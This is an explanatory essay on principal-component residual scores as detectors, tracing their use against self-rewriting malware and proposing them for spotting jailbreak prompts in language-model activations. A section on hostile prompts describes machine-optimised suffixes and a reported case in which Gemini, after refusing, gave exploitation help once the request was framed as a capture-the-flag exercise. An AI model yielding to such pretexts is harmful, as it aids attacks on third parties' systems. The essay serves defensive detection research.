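# Principal-component residuals as a detector of disguised inputs, from metamorphic malware to jailbreak prompts

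## Self-rewriting malware, jailbreak prompts and the proposed common test

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data vectors varies most. A few of those directions often describe the whole set fairly well. The residual is the part of a new example that they fail to reproduce, and it roughly measures how badly the example fits. Between 2011 and 2015, computer-security researchers used PCA-based scores to recognise metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code each time it spreads. Language models face a loosely similar problem when people disguise requests that a model would normally refuse, which they can do in practically unlimited ways. The question is whether a residual test on the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt can detect the disguised ones.

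### Why signature scanners fail on code that rewrites itself

The simplest antivirus scanner looks for a signature, a sequence of bytes that is typical of one virus and unlikely to appear in any other program. Konstantinou (2008), in *Metamorphic Virus*, writes that a signature needs about sixteen bytes for older, 16-bit malware and more for later kinds. The method works as long as every copy of the virus contains the signature, so virus writers began making copies without it.

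Virus writers began with encryption. An encrypted virus scrambles its body with a key, and changing the key at each infection changes the bytes. But a scrambled program cannot run, so the virus has to carry a short unscrambled routine, the decryptor, that restores the rest. Early encrypted viruses carried the same decryptor in every copy, and scanners took their signature from it. Polymorphic viruses removed this fixed signature by generating a new decryptor for each infection. The first known polymorphic virus, 1260, scattered do-nothing instructions among the working ones. Its copies shared no sequence longer than three bytes, which is too short to serve as a signature.

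Polymorphic code can still be detected because the body under the encryption never changes. Fiñones and Fernandez (2006), in *Solving the metamorphic puzzle*, describe how scanners do this with an emulator, a software imitation of a computer. The scanner runs the suspect program inside the emulator and periodically inspects the memory. Eventually the virus unpacks itself, and an ordinary signature can then detect it.

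Metamorphic malware removes this last constant. It rewrites its whole body at each infection while keeping its function, so a scanner will find no fixed code on disk or in memory, however long it waits. The metamorphic engine, the component that does the rewriting, uses a fairly small set of operations. It can insert idle code, meaning instructions that never run or don't affect the outcome. It can replace one instruction, or a short group of them, with another that has the same effect; for example, a processor has several ways of setting a value to zero. It can rename registers, the small storage slots inside a processor, so that a value is kept in a different slot. It can also cut the program into blocks, shuffle them, and link them with jumps so that they still execute in the original order.

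These operations differ considerably in strength. Renaming registers leaves much of the code unchanged, and Konstantinou notes that a signature with wildcards (positions where any byte will do) is enough to catch Regswap, a 1998 virus that relied on renaming alone. Shuffling blocks gave the Ghost virus, which had ten subroutines, 10! = 3,628,800 possible arrangements. Wong (2006), in *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, points out that search strings may still find it, presumably because shuffling leaves each subroutine intact.

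Advanced engines combine all these techniques. Simile, released in 2002, translates its own code into an intermediate form, removes the padding that earlier generations added, shuffles the blocks, adds new padding, and translates the result back into machine code. Without the removal step, the virus would grow with every generation. The code for these steps makes up about 90% of Simile's roughly 14,000 lines.

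Rewriting its own code helped malware evade signature scanners. *MetaHunt* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2009 study in which 40 scanners detected only 12.6% of the files infected by one metamorphic virus, Lexotan32, and no single scanner found them all. Metamorphic malware nevertheless remained uncommon. The paper attributes this mainly to the difficulty of writing a full metamorphic engine.

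Language models may be changing that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program with a version designed to prompt Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. When Google found it, the program was still in development and could not compromise a device. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports a cruder approach in a real intrusion, where an attacker used a one-off AI-written script to map the victim's network. Such a script does not rewrite itself, but much like code that does, it defeats signatures because scanners have no earlier copy to match. However, Kovacs's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (2026) reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had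 reached machines in actual use.

### What a language model computes when it reads a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer uses the vectors of earlier tokens to compute an adjustment to each vector, then adds the adjustment to that vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

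The activation at a prompt's last token can carry information about all the tokens before it, and the model uses it to predict the next token. This activation suits a PCA-based detector because PCA needs vectors of equal length, and the activation has the same number of entries whatever the prompt's length or wording.

Engineers call the running vector that accumulates the layers' adjustments the "residual stream". The name comes from a style of network design in which each layer computes only a correction, or "residual", to add to its input. It is unrelated to the PCA residual, which is the part of a vector that a statistical summary fails to reproduce. The proposed test computes the PCA residual of a vector taken from the residual stream.

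### Two kinds of hostile prompt

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help breaking into a computer. A jailbreak prompt is worded to get the model to answer such a request anyway. It is one kind of adversarial input, which is any input designed to make a model misbehave. The two kinds discussed below look nothing alike.

An optimisation program produces a machine-searched string by attaching tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly trying replacements and keeping those that make a compliant answer more likely. The search doesn't favour readable text unless the attacker adds that requirement, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments and stray punctuation that a person would notice at a glance.

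Fluent reframing changes the story around the request. In a case reported by Google Threat Intelligence Group in 2025, an attacker whom Google links to China asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system, and Gemini declined. The attacker then presented the request as part of a capture-the-flag exercise, a cybersecurity competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The attacker later used the same pretext for phishing and other work. Another group, which Google ties to Iran, posed as a student with a final university project.

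Google adds that the competition prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. Their wording was not strange, which is a problem for any detector that looks for strangeness. If such a prompt leaves a trace in the activations, something other than odd wording must cause it.

### PCA as a picture

If several thousand points in a room all lie close to a tilted sheet of glass, two coordinates measured along the sheet locate each point nearly as precisely as the three needed to locate it exactly. PCA finds the sheet from the points alone. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. These two directions span the sheet, which is the principal subspace.

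The projection of a new point is the closest point to it on the sheet. The perpendicular from the sheet to the new point is the residual, and its squared length is the residual score. With activations, the room has thousands of dimensions and the sheet may have dozens, but the construction is the same.

The meaning of a score depends on the reference set, which is the set of points used to fit the sheet. If the sheet is fitted to ordinary, benign prompts, a large residual is grounds for suspicion. This gives a one-class detector, which learns from a single class and flags whatever does not resemble it. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it could catch a disguise that nobody has seen before. If the sheet is fitted to a family of malware instead, a small residual is grounds for suspicion, because it means the input is close to that family.

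### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Two measures of a detector's quality come up repeatedly, and one invented example is enough to define both. Suppose a detector scores four jailbreak prompts 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Four jailbreaks and five harmless prompts make 20 pairs. The jailbreak scoring 9 scores higher than all five harmless prompts, those scoring 7 and 6 each score higher than four, and the one scoring 3 scores higher than two. The jailbreak therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

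The detector needs a threshold above which it flags an input. With a threshold of 5.5, it catches three of the four jailbreaks but also flags one in five harmless prompts (a false-positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 8.5 reduces the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses three of the four jailbreaks. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

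A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still raise too many false alarms to be practical. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 10,000 of them. Wong similarly argues that too many false alarms from antivirus software destroy users' trust, and that users may then dismiss a real attack as another mistake.

### The analogy in three premises

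Malware writers and jailbreak writers both change how something looks while trying to preserve what it does. This resemblance alone does not justify using one field's detection method in the other. The argument for doing so needs three premises, each of which could be false even if the other two are true.

Premise 1: Disguised variants share a structure that the disguise does not remove.

For malware, Wong argues that some similarity must survive because the variants of a virus have to keep the same functionality. Wong's own measurements show that little of it may be visible. Wong reduced each program to its sequence of opcodes (the part of an instruction that names the operation), looked for stretches where two programs matched, and took the average share of each program that those stretches covered. Twenty variants from one virus-writing kit, NGVCK, averaged about 10% similarity, while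 twenty ordinary utility programs with no common purpose averaged about 35%. Variants from three other kits were much more alike, with averages between 60% and 75%. The NGVCK variants might still share structure of another kind, but their common function does not guarantee that a given measurement will detect it. The premise that some similarity survives is even more speculative for jailbreaks, since a string of noise and a story about a competition have little visibly in common.

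Premise 2: A linear subspace of low dimension captures that structure.

PCA can only fit flat sheets. It would summarise points on the surface of a ball badly, even though they have a definite structure, because no flat sheet passes close to all of them. Whether malware variants or activations lie near a flat sheet depends on how we turn them into vectors, and only experiments can show whether they do.

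Premise 3: The attacker cannot cheaply leave the subspace, if it describes the attacks, or imitate it, if it describes ordinary inputs.

The malware literature offers a qualified reason for optimism. Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues observe in *The Design Space of Metamorphic Malware* that an engine which travels inside the malware must be able to transform its own output, so it has to handle in the next generation any disguise it adds in this one. For example, inserting jumps over junk bytes confuses the simplest technique for turning bytes back into instructions. The engine then cannot use that technique to read its own code, and the malware's author has to build something more complicated. This added difficulty limits how far variants can drift.

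However, malware does not have to carry its metamorphic engine. Wang and colleagues note that malware writers can keep the engine separate and generate the variants in advance, as NGVCK does. Among the kits Wong compared, NGVCK produced the variants that were least alike. Jailbreak authors can likewise prepare a prompt with any tools available, since the prompt does not have to read or rewrite itself and only has to work once on the model.

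## What the residual measures and what it ignores

All three premises concern a subspace, and to use any of them, a detector has to turn an input's position relative to that subspace into a number. There are several ways to do this, and they often rank different inputs as the most unusual. The residual is the input's distance from the subspace. It doesn't depend on where along the subspace the input falls, so a very unusual input can have a residual of zero.

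### The residual score, step by step

*Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (Yuan, Minervini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard calculation before adapting it to quantum data. The calculation starts from n reference vectors with p entries each.

1. Average the reference vectors and subtract this mean from each of them (centring).
2. Form the covariance matrix, a p-by-p table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together.
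3. Find the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, uₚ of this matrix. They are directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1. The eigenvalue λⱼ that goes with uⱼ is the variance of the reference set along that direction. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
4. Keep the first k eigenvectors, which span the principal subspace.
5. Subtract the same mean from the new vector to get z. Find its coordinate yⱼ along each kept eigenvector by multiplying z and uⱼ entry by entry and adding up the products. The projection of z is y₁u₁ + … + yₖuₖ.
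6. Subtract the projection from z. The squared length of the remainder is the residual score, Q.

Q is therefore the sum of the squared coordinates along the directions left out of the subspace:

Q = yₖ₊₁² + … + yₚ²

Since all the directions are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared distance from the mean into two parts:

‖z‖² = (y₁² + … + yₖ²) + Q

The bracketed term is the in-subspace part. The split also reduces computation, because a detector can compute k coordinates and the length of z, then get Q by subtraction, without computing the thousands of remaining coordinates.

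Yuan and colleagues stress that centring is part of the model, not just data preparation. Without it, the score measures departures from the origin, which may be far from all of the data, instead of departures from the mean of the reference set.

### From quality control to face space

Jackson and Mudholkar gave an early formal treatment of the test for industrial quality control in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979). To find outliers, they proposed tests for the residuals of a single observation and of a group of observations. They assumed that the covariance matrix was known, which they considered reasonable for many quality-control applications. The designer of a detector for language-model activations instead has to estimate the matrix from whatever prompts are available.

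Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, used the same quantity to recognise faces. They treated a photograph as a vector of pixel brightnesses, so a 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a vector with 65,536 entries. Because faces have roughly the same layout, their images lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension. In many of their tests, Turk and Pentland fitted PCA to 16 portraits and kept seven components. They called each component an "eigenface" because it is itself an image that looks like a ghostly face, and they called the subspace the components span "face space".

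The system measures two distances for each new image. The first is the residual, the image's distance from face space, which the system uses to decide whether the image is a face. The second is an in-subspace distance, which compares the image with each known person after both are projected onto face space. The system identifies the face by finding the person whose seven stored coordinates are nearest to the image's own.

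The system needs the residual because projection discards so much information. An unlimited number of images share any given set of seven coordinates, and most of them look nothing like a face. In an example from Turk and Pentland, two portraits from the reference set had distances from face space of 29.8 and 58.5, while an image that was not a face had a distance of 5,217.4. The coordinates of such an image may still be close to a known person's, and a system that used only in-subspace distance would then report a match. This matters for the malware literature because some scores, such as the one in Jidigam's *Metamorphic Detection Using Singular Value Decomposition* (2013), measure the distance between projected coordinates rather than the residual.

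Turk and Pentland also found that the subspace is sensitive to how the faces are presented. They tested identification on about 2,500 images of 16 people, requiring the system to name someone each time. It was right about 96% of the time when the lighting differed from the reference portraits, 85% when the head was tilted differently, and 64% when the head was a different size. They explain that a change of lighting leaves neighbouring pixels correlated, whereas a change of size largely destroys the correlation between one image and another, so the resized face is far from the original in pixel terms. They add that a sudden large change, such as a disguise, would fool the method, as it fools people who are not looking carefully.

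### Distances that take the spread into account

The in-subspace part of the squared distance treats every kept direction alike. Hotelling's T-squared divides each squared coordinate by the variance of the reference set in that direction:

T² = y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₖ²/λₖ

T² divides by the estimated variance in each direction, so a given shift counts for more where the reference set varies little. Yuan and colleagues recommend T² when anomalies are likely to stay inside the subspace but lie unusually far along one of its less variable directions. They treat the residual as the default because it directly tests whether an input has left the subspace and does not require dividing by estimated variances.

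Squared Mahalanobis distance applies the same division in all p directions:

D² = T² + (yₖ₊₁²/λₖ₊₁ + … + yₚ²/λₚ)

The bracketed term is the whitened residual. Whitening means rescaling the data so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses a whitened residual in its jailbreak detector, FrameShield. The total D² does not depend on k, which only determines how D² is divided between T² and the residual.

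The leftover directions with the most variance tend to dominate the plain residual, while the whitened residual gives all leftover directions equal weight, including those whose variance is tiny and hard to estimate. If a leftover direction has zero variance, the whitened residual is undefined because whitening would divide by zero. This happens when there are too few samples. A set of n vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions around its mean, so 16 portraits with 16,384 pixels each give at most 15 nonzero eigenvalues.

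Moghaddam and Pentland (1995), in *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection*, found a compromise. They replaced all the leftover eigenvalues with a single number, ρ, which gives an approximate squared Mahalanobis distance of

T² + Q/ρ

Moghaddam and Pentland showed that the best choice of ρ is the average of the leftover eigenvalues. For Gaussian data, this choice minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the approximate one, and makes the estimated distance correct on average. They call the residual the "distance from feature space" and its counterpart within the subspace the "distance in feature space".

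They then tested whether including position within the subspace improved detection. On about 7,000 portraits, they compared three ways of locating the left eye: matching against an average eye, the residual from a five-dimensional subspace, and the combined score. The combined score gave the best trade-off between detections and false alarms. At a 95% detection rate, its false-alarm rate was almost 100 times lower than that of the average-eye template. For eyes at least, position within the subspace carried useful information that the residual ignores.

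T² can also miss unusual inputs when the reference set forms several clusters. Suppose half the reference vectors lie far to the left of the mean and half far to the right. A new vector exactly at the mean has a T² of zero and a residual of zero, yet it resembles none of the examples. Moghaddam and Pentland handled such cases by fitting a mixture of several Gaussians to the in-subspace coordinates. Benign prompts about cooking, law and programming might well form clusters like these, and then neither Q nor T² would flag an input that fell between them.

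### The angle to one component

A detector can also measure the angle θ between a vector and the first principal component. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, does this with activations from which no mean has been subtracted. For such a vector x and a component u of length 1, the definition of the angle is

cos θ = (x · u)/‖x‖

where x · u is the coordinate of x along u. If r is the remainder after projecting x onto u, then ‖x‖² = (x · u)² + ‖r‖². Dividing by ‖x‖² gives

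sin² θ = ‖r‖²/‖x‖²

When k = 1 and the data are not centred, the squared sine of the angle between a vector x and the component is the fraction of x's squared length left as residual. Doubling the length of x quadruples its residual but leaves the angle unchanged. The angle is 0° for a vector pointing along the component and 180° for one pointing the opposite way, but the squared sine is zero for both.

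### Three points that the scores rank differently

Suppose a reference set in three dimensions has its mean at the origin and its principal components along the three axes, with variances of 9, 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 3, 2 and 0.5). The detector keeps the first two components, so the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes.

Point A is (6, 0, 0), two standard deviations out along the first axis. Point B is (0, 0, 1.5), three standard deviations out along the third. Point C is (3, 2, 0.5), one standard deviation out along each axis.

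| Score | A | B | C | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the mean | 36 | 2.25 | 13.25 | A, C, B |
| In-subspace part | 36 | 0 | 13 | A, C, B |
| Residual Q | 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 | B, C, A |
| T² | 4 | 0 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Whitened residual | 0 | 9 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4 | 9 | 3 | B, A, C |
| Angle to the first component | 0° | 90° | 34.5° | B, C, A |
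| Squared sine of that angle | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | B, C, A |

For C, T² is 9/9 + 4/4 = 2 and the whitened residual is 0.25/0.25 = 1, which add up to a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3. That is the average for the reference set, so C is an ordinary point, yet it ranks as more suspicious than A by its residual.

The residual and T² put the three points in opposite orders. Moving A out to (60, 0, 0) would raise its T² to 400 and leave its residual at zero. B projects onto the mean, so a detector that used only in-subspace distance from the mean would score B as perfectly typical and give the same score to (0, 0, 1500). Within the subspace, A and B are 6 apart, and C is 3.61 from each of them.

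The angle ranks the points here in the same order as the residual does, but it doesn't reflect the residual's size. The point (0, 0, 0.001) is almost at the mean and has a residual of 0.000001, yet its angle to the first component is 90°, the same as B's.

Real data can show the same split. *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995) analysed 55 batches of a polymer made by DuPont. Each batch had ten measurements at 100 points in time, or 1,000 numbers, which the analysis reduced to two components. Batches 50 to 55 stood out because of their position within the plane, and batch 49 because of its residual. All seven had a final quality measurement beyond the acceptable limit or very close to it. The analysis did not single out batches 40, 41 and 42, which also failed badly on quality, so some defects evidently left little trace in either the position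 or the residual.

Nomikos and MacGregor had fitted these two components to all 55 batches, including the bad ones. This may partly explain why six of the bad batches appeared within the plane, since PCA tilts the plane towards any group of points that adds a lot of variance. The same could happen if a supposedly benign reference set contained jailbreak prompts. The subspace would then partly describe the attacks, and the attacks' residuals would shrink.

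### Choosing how many components to keep

The most common rule is to choose a share of the total variance, then keep the smallest number of components, k, that reaches it. In the three-point example, the total variance is 13.25. One component accounts for 67.9% of it and two account for 98.1%. Farzam and colleagues use a target of 80%, which gives k = 2 here. A target of 65% would give k = 1.

With one component, the second coordinate becomes part of the residual. C's residual rises from 0.25 to 4.25 while B's stays at 2.25, so C replaces B as the most suspicious point, even though the points and the reference set are the same.

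The broken-stick rule keeps a component if it explains more variance than chance would suggest. If a stick breaks at random into three pieces, the longest will on average be 61.1% of its length, the next 27.8% and the shortest 11.1%. The components in the example account for 67.9%, 30.2% and 1.9% of the variance. Only the first two exceed their benchmarks, so the rule keeps two. Nomikos and MacGregor call the rule crude and restrict it to data in which every variable has been scaled to the same variance, which is not the case here.

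Nomikos and MacGregor prefer cross-validation for choosing the number of components in a model that will judge future observations. The analyst leaves out one reference example, fits PCA to the others, and measures how well the missing example can be reconstructed with each number of components. The analyst repeats this for every example and stops adding components when they no longer improve the reconstruction. However, Nomikos and MacGregor say there is no sound statistical test for this procedure, and they advise weighing several criteria together.

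In *PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Network Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues discuss an earlier critique of PCA for monitoring computer-network traffic, which found that small changes in k had large effects on the false-positive rate. They argue that the fault lay in how network researchers had applied the method. Among other things, those researchers had chosen k by retained variance, which Camacho and colleagues consider impractical in most monitoring work, and had looked for anomalies only in the residual. Camacho and colleagues accept that the residual generally detects more than T², but consider the two complementary and recommend monitoring both.

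Yuan and colleagues point out that the score is also unstable when two eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff are nearly equal. A little noise can swap their order, and the score jumps as a direction enters or leaves the subspace. Their method lets directions near the cutoff count partially towards the residual.

All of these rules use only the reference set, so they cannot show whether the attacks a detector will face differ from benign inputs in the directions it keeps or in the residual directions.

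### Setting the threshold

If the reference data are Gaussian, a threshold can be read from a standard chi-squared table. Each coordinate divided by its standard deviation then follows the standard normal distribution, and the sum of m such squared coordinates follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. The whitened residual therefore has p − k degrees of freedom, and T² has k.

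In the example with k = 2, the whitened residual has one degree of freedom. Its 95th percentile is 3.84, which corresponds to a plain residual of 3.84 × 0.25 = 0.96. B's residual of 2.25 exceeds this threshold, and C's is well below it. T² has two degrees of freedom and a 95th percentile of 5.99. A's score of 4 is below that, so neither test would flag A at this level.

With k = 1, the threshold for the plain residual rises above 15 because the residual now includes a direction with a variance of 4. B's residual is still 2.25, so the detector no longer flags it. When the subspace is too small, ordinary variation in a higher-variance direction can hide an anomaly in a lower-variance one.

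The plain residual is harder to handle when several directions are left over, because their variances differ and the sum is no longer exactly chi-squared. One solution is to approximate it by a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant. Let θ₁ be the sum of the leftover eigenvalues and θ₂ the sum of their squares. For Gaussian data, Q has mean θ₁ and variance 2θ₂. A chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom, multiplied by g, has the same mean and variance if

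g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂

For k = 1, the leftover variances are 4 and 0.25, which gives h = 1.12. The residual behaves almost as if there were one leftover direction instead of two, because the larger variance dominates. *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, SAS's documentation for a commercial monitoring program, gives a version of this approximation that matches the mean and variance of the observed scores, so it does not need the eigenvalues.

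Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation instead raises Q to a power h₀, chosen so that the result is roughly normal. With θ₃ as the sum of the cubed leftover eigenvalues, the threshold is

θ₁ [1 + c√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀), where h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

Here c is the matching percentile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5%. In the example with k = 2, the formula gives 0.94, close to the exact 0.96.

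Both approximations rely on the Gaussian assumption, which is most likely to cause errors in the tails. Suppose the third coordinate in the example has the same variance of 0.25 but follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary points would flag 6.3%, which is tolerable. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% would flag about 0.95%, nearly ten times as many as intended. A detector that screens large numbers of harmless prompts needs a threshold far out in the tail, where this kind of error would cause many extra false alarms.

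A separate problem is that PCA picks the directions that best fit a limited reference set, so the reference examples have smaller residuals than new examples of the same kind. In the extreme case of 16 portraits and 15 components, every reference portrait has a residual of zero, so any new portrait looks anomalous by comparison.

Camacho and colleagues recommend a correction that helps with both problems. The analyst removes anomalies from the reference data, scores each remaining example with a model fitted to the others, then adjusts the threshold until the share of examples above it equals the intended false-positive rate. This method assumes no particular distribution, but it needs a lot of data. With a thousand benign prompts and a rate of 0.1%, only one prompt would be above the threshold, so a single odd prompt could shift the threshold substantially.

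## What the malware studies scored and found

The malware studies used known viruses as the reference set, so a low score flagged a file as a virus. They reported good results, some nearly perfect. These results are weak evidence for the residual test because Jidigam's 2013 project scored files by distance within the subspace rather than by residual, and the earlier projects probably did the same.

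### From eigenfaces to eigenviruses

*Eigenviruses for metamorphic virus recognition* (Saleh, Mohamed and Nabi, 2011) reported a high detection rate and very few false positives. The system could also learn new virus patterns for later use. *Unknown Metamorphic Malware Detection* (Kuriakose and Vinod) explains that the idea came from eigenfaces. Photographs of one face differ with the person's age, the pose and the light, much as copies of one virus differ from infection to infection.

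Kuriakose and Vinod report that, on 1,000 metamorphic malware files and 250 benign programs, the system detected all the malware and wrongly flagged ten benign programs (4%). That rate would be far too high for a scanner working alone. Saleh (2012) also compared the same approach with well-known antivirus engines in the thesis *Towards Metamorphic Virus Recognition Using Eigenviruses*.

Deshpande (2012), in *Eigenvalue Analysis for Metamorphic Detection*, computed the eigenvectors from opcode sequences and reported very good results on highly metamorphic malware. The 2014 journal version used raw bytes, and the score worked on a family that evades statistical detectors. It also tried opcodes, but they did not improve the results. This is a little surprising, because renaming registers changes a program's bytes but not its opcodes.

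Kuriakose and Vinod write that Saleh and colleagues projected each unseen file onto the subspace and then measured its Euclidean distance from the training data within that subspace. Jidigam, who builds on the method in Deshpande's line of work, calls it similar, so Deshpande probably used the same kind of score.

### Jidigam's algorithm

Jidigam fitted a separate subspace to each virus family instead of putting several families into one reference set, as Saleh and colleagues had. Jidigam also switched to singular value decomposition (SVD), which factorises a matrix to find the same kind of directions as PCA. *Singular value decomposition and metamorphic detection* (Jidigam, Austin and Stamp, 2015) describes SVD as one specific implementation of PCA.

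The 2013 procedure is as follows.

1. Take M variants of one family and extract the raw bytes of each variant's code section. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the bytes of one variant, in order, form a column.
2. Let N be the length of the longest variant. Add zeros to the end of every shorter column, then put the columns side by side to form an N-by-M matrix, A.
3. Leave the mean in. Jidigam argues that subtracting byte values makes no sense.
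4. Find the eigenvectors of AAᵀ, scale each to length 1, and sort them by eigenvalue.
5. Keep the first k eigenvectors. Jidigam chose k by experiment and recommended k = 1.
6. Compute each variant's coordinate along each kept eigenvector. Jidigam calls these coordinates weights.
7. Cut a new file to N bytes, or add zeros if it is too short, and compute its weights in the same way. Measure the Euclidean distance between these weights and those of each training variant. A distance below the threshold means that the file probably belongs to the family.

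Step 4 needs a shortcut because AAᵀ has N rows and N columns. For variants 100,000 bytes long, that is ten billion entries. Jidigam instead finds the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which has only M rows and M columns. If v is one of them, with eigenvalue λ, then AᵀAv = λv. Multiplying both sides by A gives

AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av)

so Av is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √λ if v has length 1, and dividing by √λ gives the unit vector that the method needs.

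In step 7, both sides of the comparison are already inside the subspace. With k = 1, the score for a new file x and a training variant y is just

|u · x − u · y|

where u is the first singular vector. (Jidigam's printed formula subtracts the squares of the weights instead of squaring their differences, which is presumably a slip.) To get the residual, the procedure would have to compare x with its own projection, and it never does. This is odd, because Jidigam's introduction to eigenfaces says that projection can reconstruct a known image but not an unknown one. That is the idea behind the residual test, yet the algorithm leaves it out.

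### Why one uncentred vector is close to an average file

In centred PCA, the first component is the direction in which the reference files differ most from one another. Jidigam's first vector is something else. For a unit vector u, the average squared coordinate of the training files is

(u · m)² + (variance along u)

where m is the mean of the files. The first singular vector maximises this sum. Bytes are never negative, so the mean is usually far from the origin, and the first term dominates. It is largest when u points along m. For 80 unrelated files of random bytes, the squared length of the mean would be more than 200 times the variance in a typical direction. Jidigam did in fact find that the first singular value was far larger than the others.

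A small invented example shows the effect on the score. Suppose a family has three variants of four bytes each: (8, 2, 6, 4), (8, 4, 6, 2) and (8, 3, 6, 3). Their mean is (8, 3, 6, 3), and the first singular vector here points exactly along it. The first two eigenvalues of AAᵀ are 354 and 4. The table compares the variants with two other files. The residual is a file's squared length minus its squared weight, with no mean subtracted.

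| File | Bytes | Weight | Distance from the variants' weights | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variant | 8, 2, 6, 4 | 10.86 | 0 | 2 |
| Second variant | 8, 4, 6, 2 | 10.86 | 0 | 2 |
| Third variant | 8, 3, 6, 3 | 10.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated file | 2, 10, 4, 16 | 10.86 | 0 | 258 |
| Half-length file | 8, 3, 0, 0 | 6.72 | 4.14 | 27.8 |

The unrelated file has a distance of zero, so Jidigam's score would accept it as a perfect member of the family, even though its residual is far larger than the variants'. The half-length file matches the family average until it ends, and Jidigam's score rejects it mainly because it is short. The two scores therefore rank the two files in opposite order.

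If the example had been centred, the first component would have pointed along (0, −1, 0, 1), the direction in which the fourth byte rises as the second falls. *Singular value decomposition and metamorphic detection* notes that the mean need not be subtracted when scoring, because leaving it in only shifts each weight by a constant. This holds for a distance between weights, where the constant cancels, but it would not hold for a residual, because the part of the mean outside the subspace would remain. The note doesn't cover fitting, where leaving the mean in changes the directions of the components.

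The closeness to an average file may also explain why such a crude score works on rewritten code. If an engine shuffles its code thoroughly, averaging many variants blurs the details and produces a nearly flat file. The weight is then roughly proportional to the sum of a file's bytes, which shuffling does not change and a fixed amount of padding changes by a similar amount each time. A residual from the same single vector would work much less well, because it would keep most of the detail in both the variants and benign programs, and so would be large for both. Replacing Jidigam's score with the residual would therefore not necessarily improve it, and might well make it worse.

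### Results on three families

Jidigam tested three families: G2, NGVCK and MWOR. G2 comes from a virus-writing kit, and its variants differ only modestly. NGVCK is the kit whose variants were least alike in Wong's measurements. MWOR is a Linux worm that other researchers built to be hard to detect. It carries its own engine, which substitutes instructions and inserts dead code (code that never runs) copied from harmless programs. The padding ratio is the amount of dead code divided by the size of the worm without it. At a ratio of 1.0, half of the padded file is dead code, and at 4.0, four fifths is. With enough padding, MWOR defeats detectors based on hidden Markov models, which model the opcode sequences typical of a family.

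MWOR had 700 files, 560 for training and 140 for testing. They covered seven padding ratios from 0.5 to 4.0, presumably with 100 files at each. NGVCK had 40 training files and 10 test files. G2 had only 10 training files and 40 test files, because Jidigam expected a weakly disguised family to need fewer training examples. Jidigam ran each experiment five times, dividing the malware differently into training and test files each time. The table gives the average AUROC over the five runs for one, two and three singular vectors. A higher value means that malware files were more often closer to the family than benign files were.

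| Family | One vector | Two vectors | Three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWOR, padding 1.0 | 0.99998 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| MWOR, padding 1.5 | 0.99998 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| MWOR, padding 2.0 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.751 |
| MWOR, padding 2.5 | 0.997 | 0.831 | 0.775 |
| MWOR, padding 3.0 | 0.994 | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| MWOR, padding 4.0 | 0.983 | 0.866 | 0.815 |
| NGVCK | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.903 |
| G2 | 0.988 | 0.701 | 0.696 |

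With one vector, padding had little effect. Even when dead code from harmless programs made up 80% of the file, the score ranked a malware file and a benign file correctly about 98% of the time. Jidigam could set a threshold that fully separated the worm from benign files at padding ratios up to about 2.0. Above that, some benign files' scores overlapped with the worm's. Jidigam attributes this to heavily padded worms sharing more instructions with benign programs.

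A few NGVCK test files scored about as high as the benign files, so Jidigam found it harder to set a clean threshold for this family. The training sets may have contributed, because they included a few unusually long variants made up mostly of do-nothing instructions. On Intel-type processors, the standard do-nothing instruction is a single byte with the value 144, so a long run of them adds the same fairly large number at every position. If a file's weight is close to a weighted sum of its bytes, as the argument above suggests, these variants would have unusual weights, and even other NGVCK files could be far from them.

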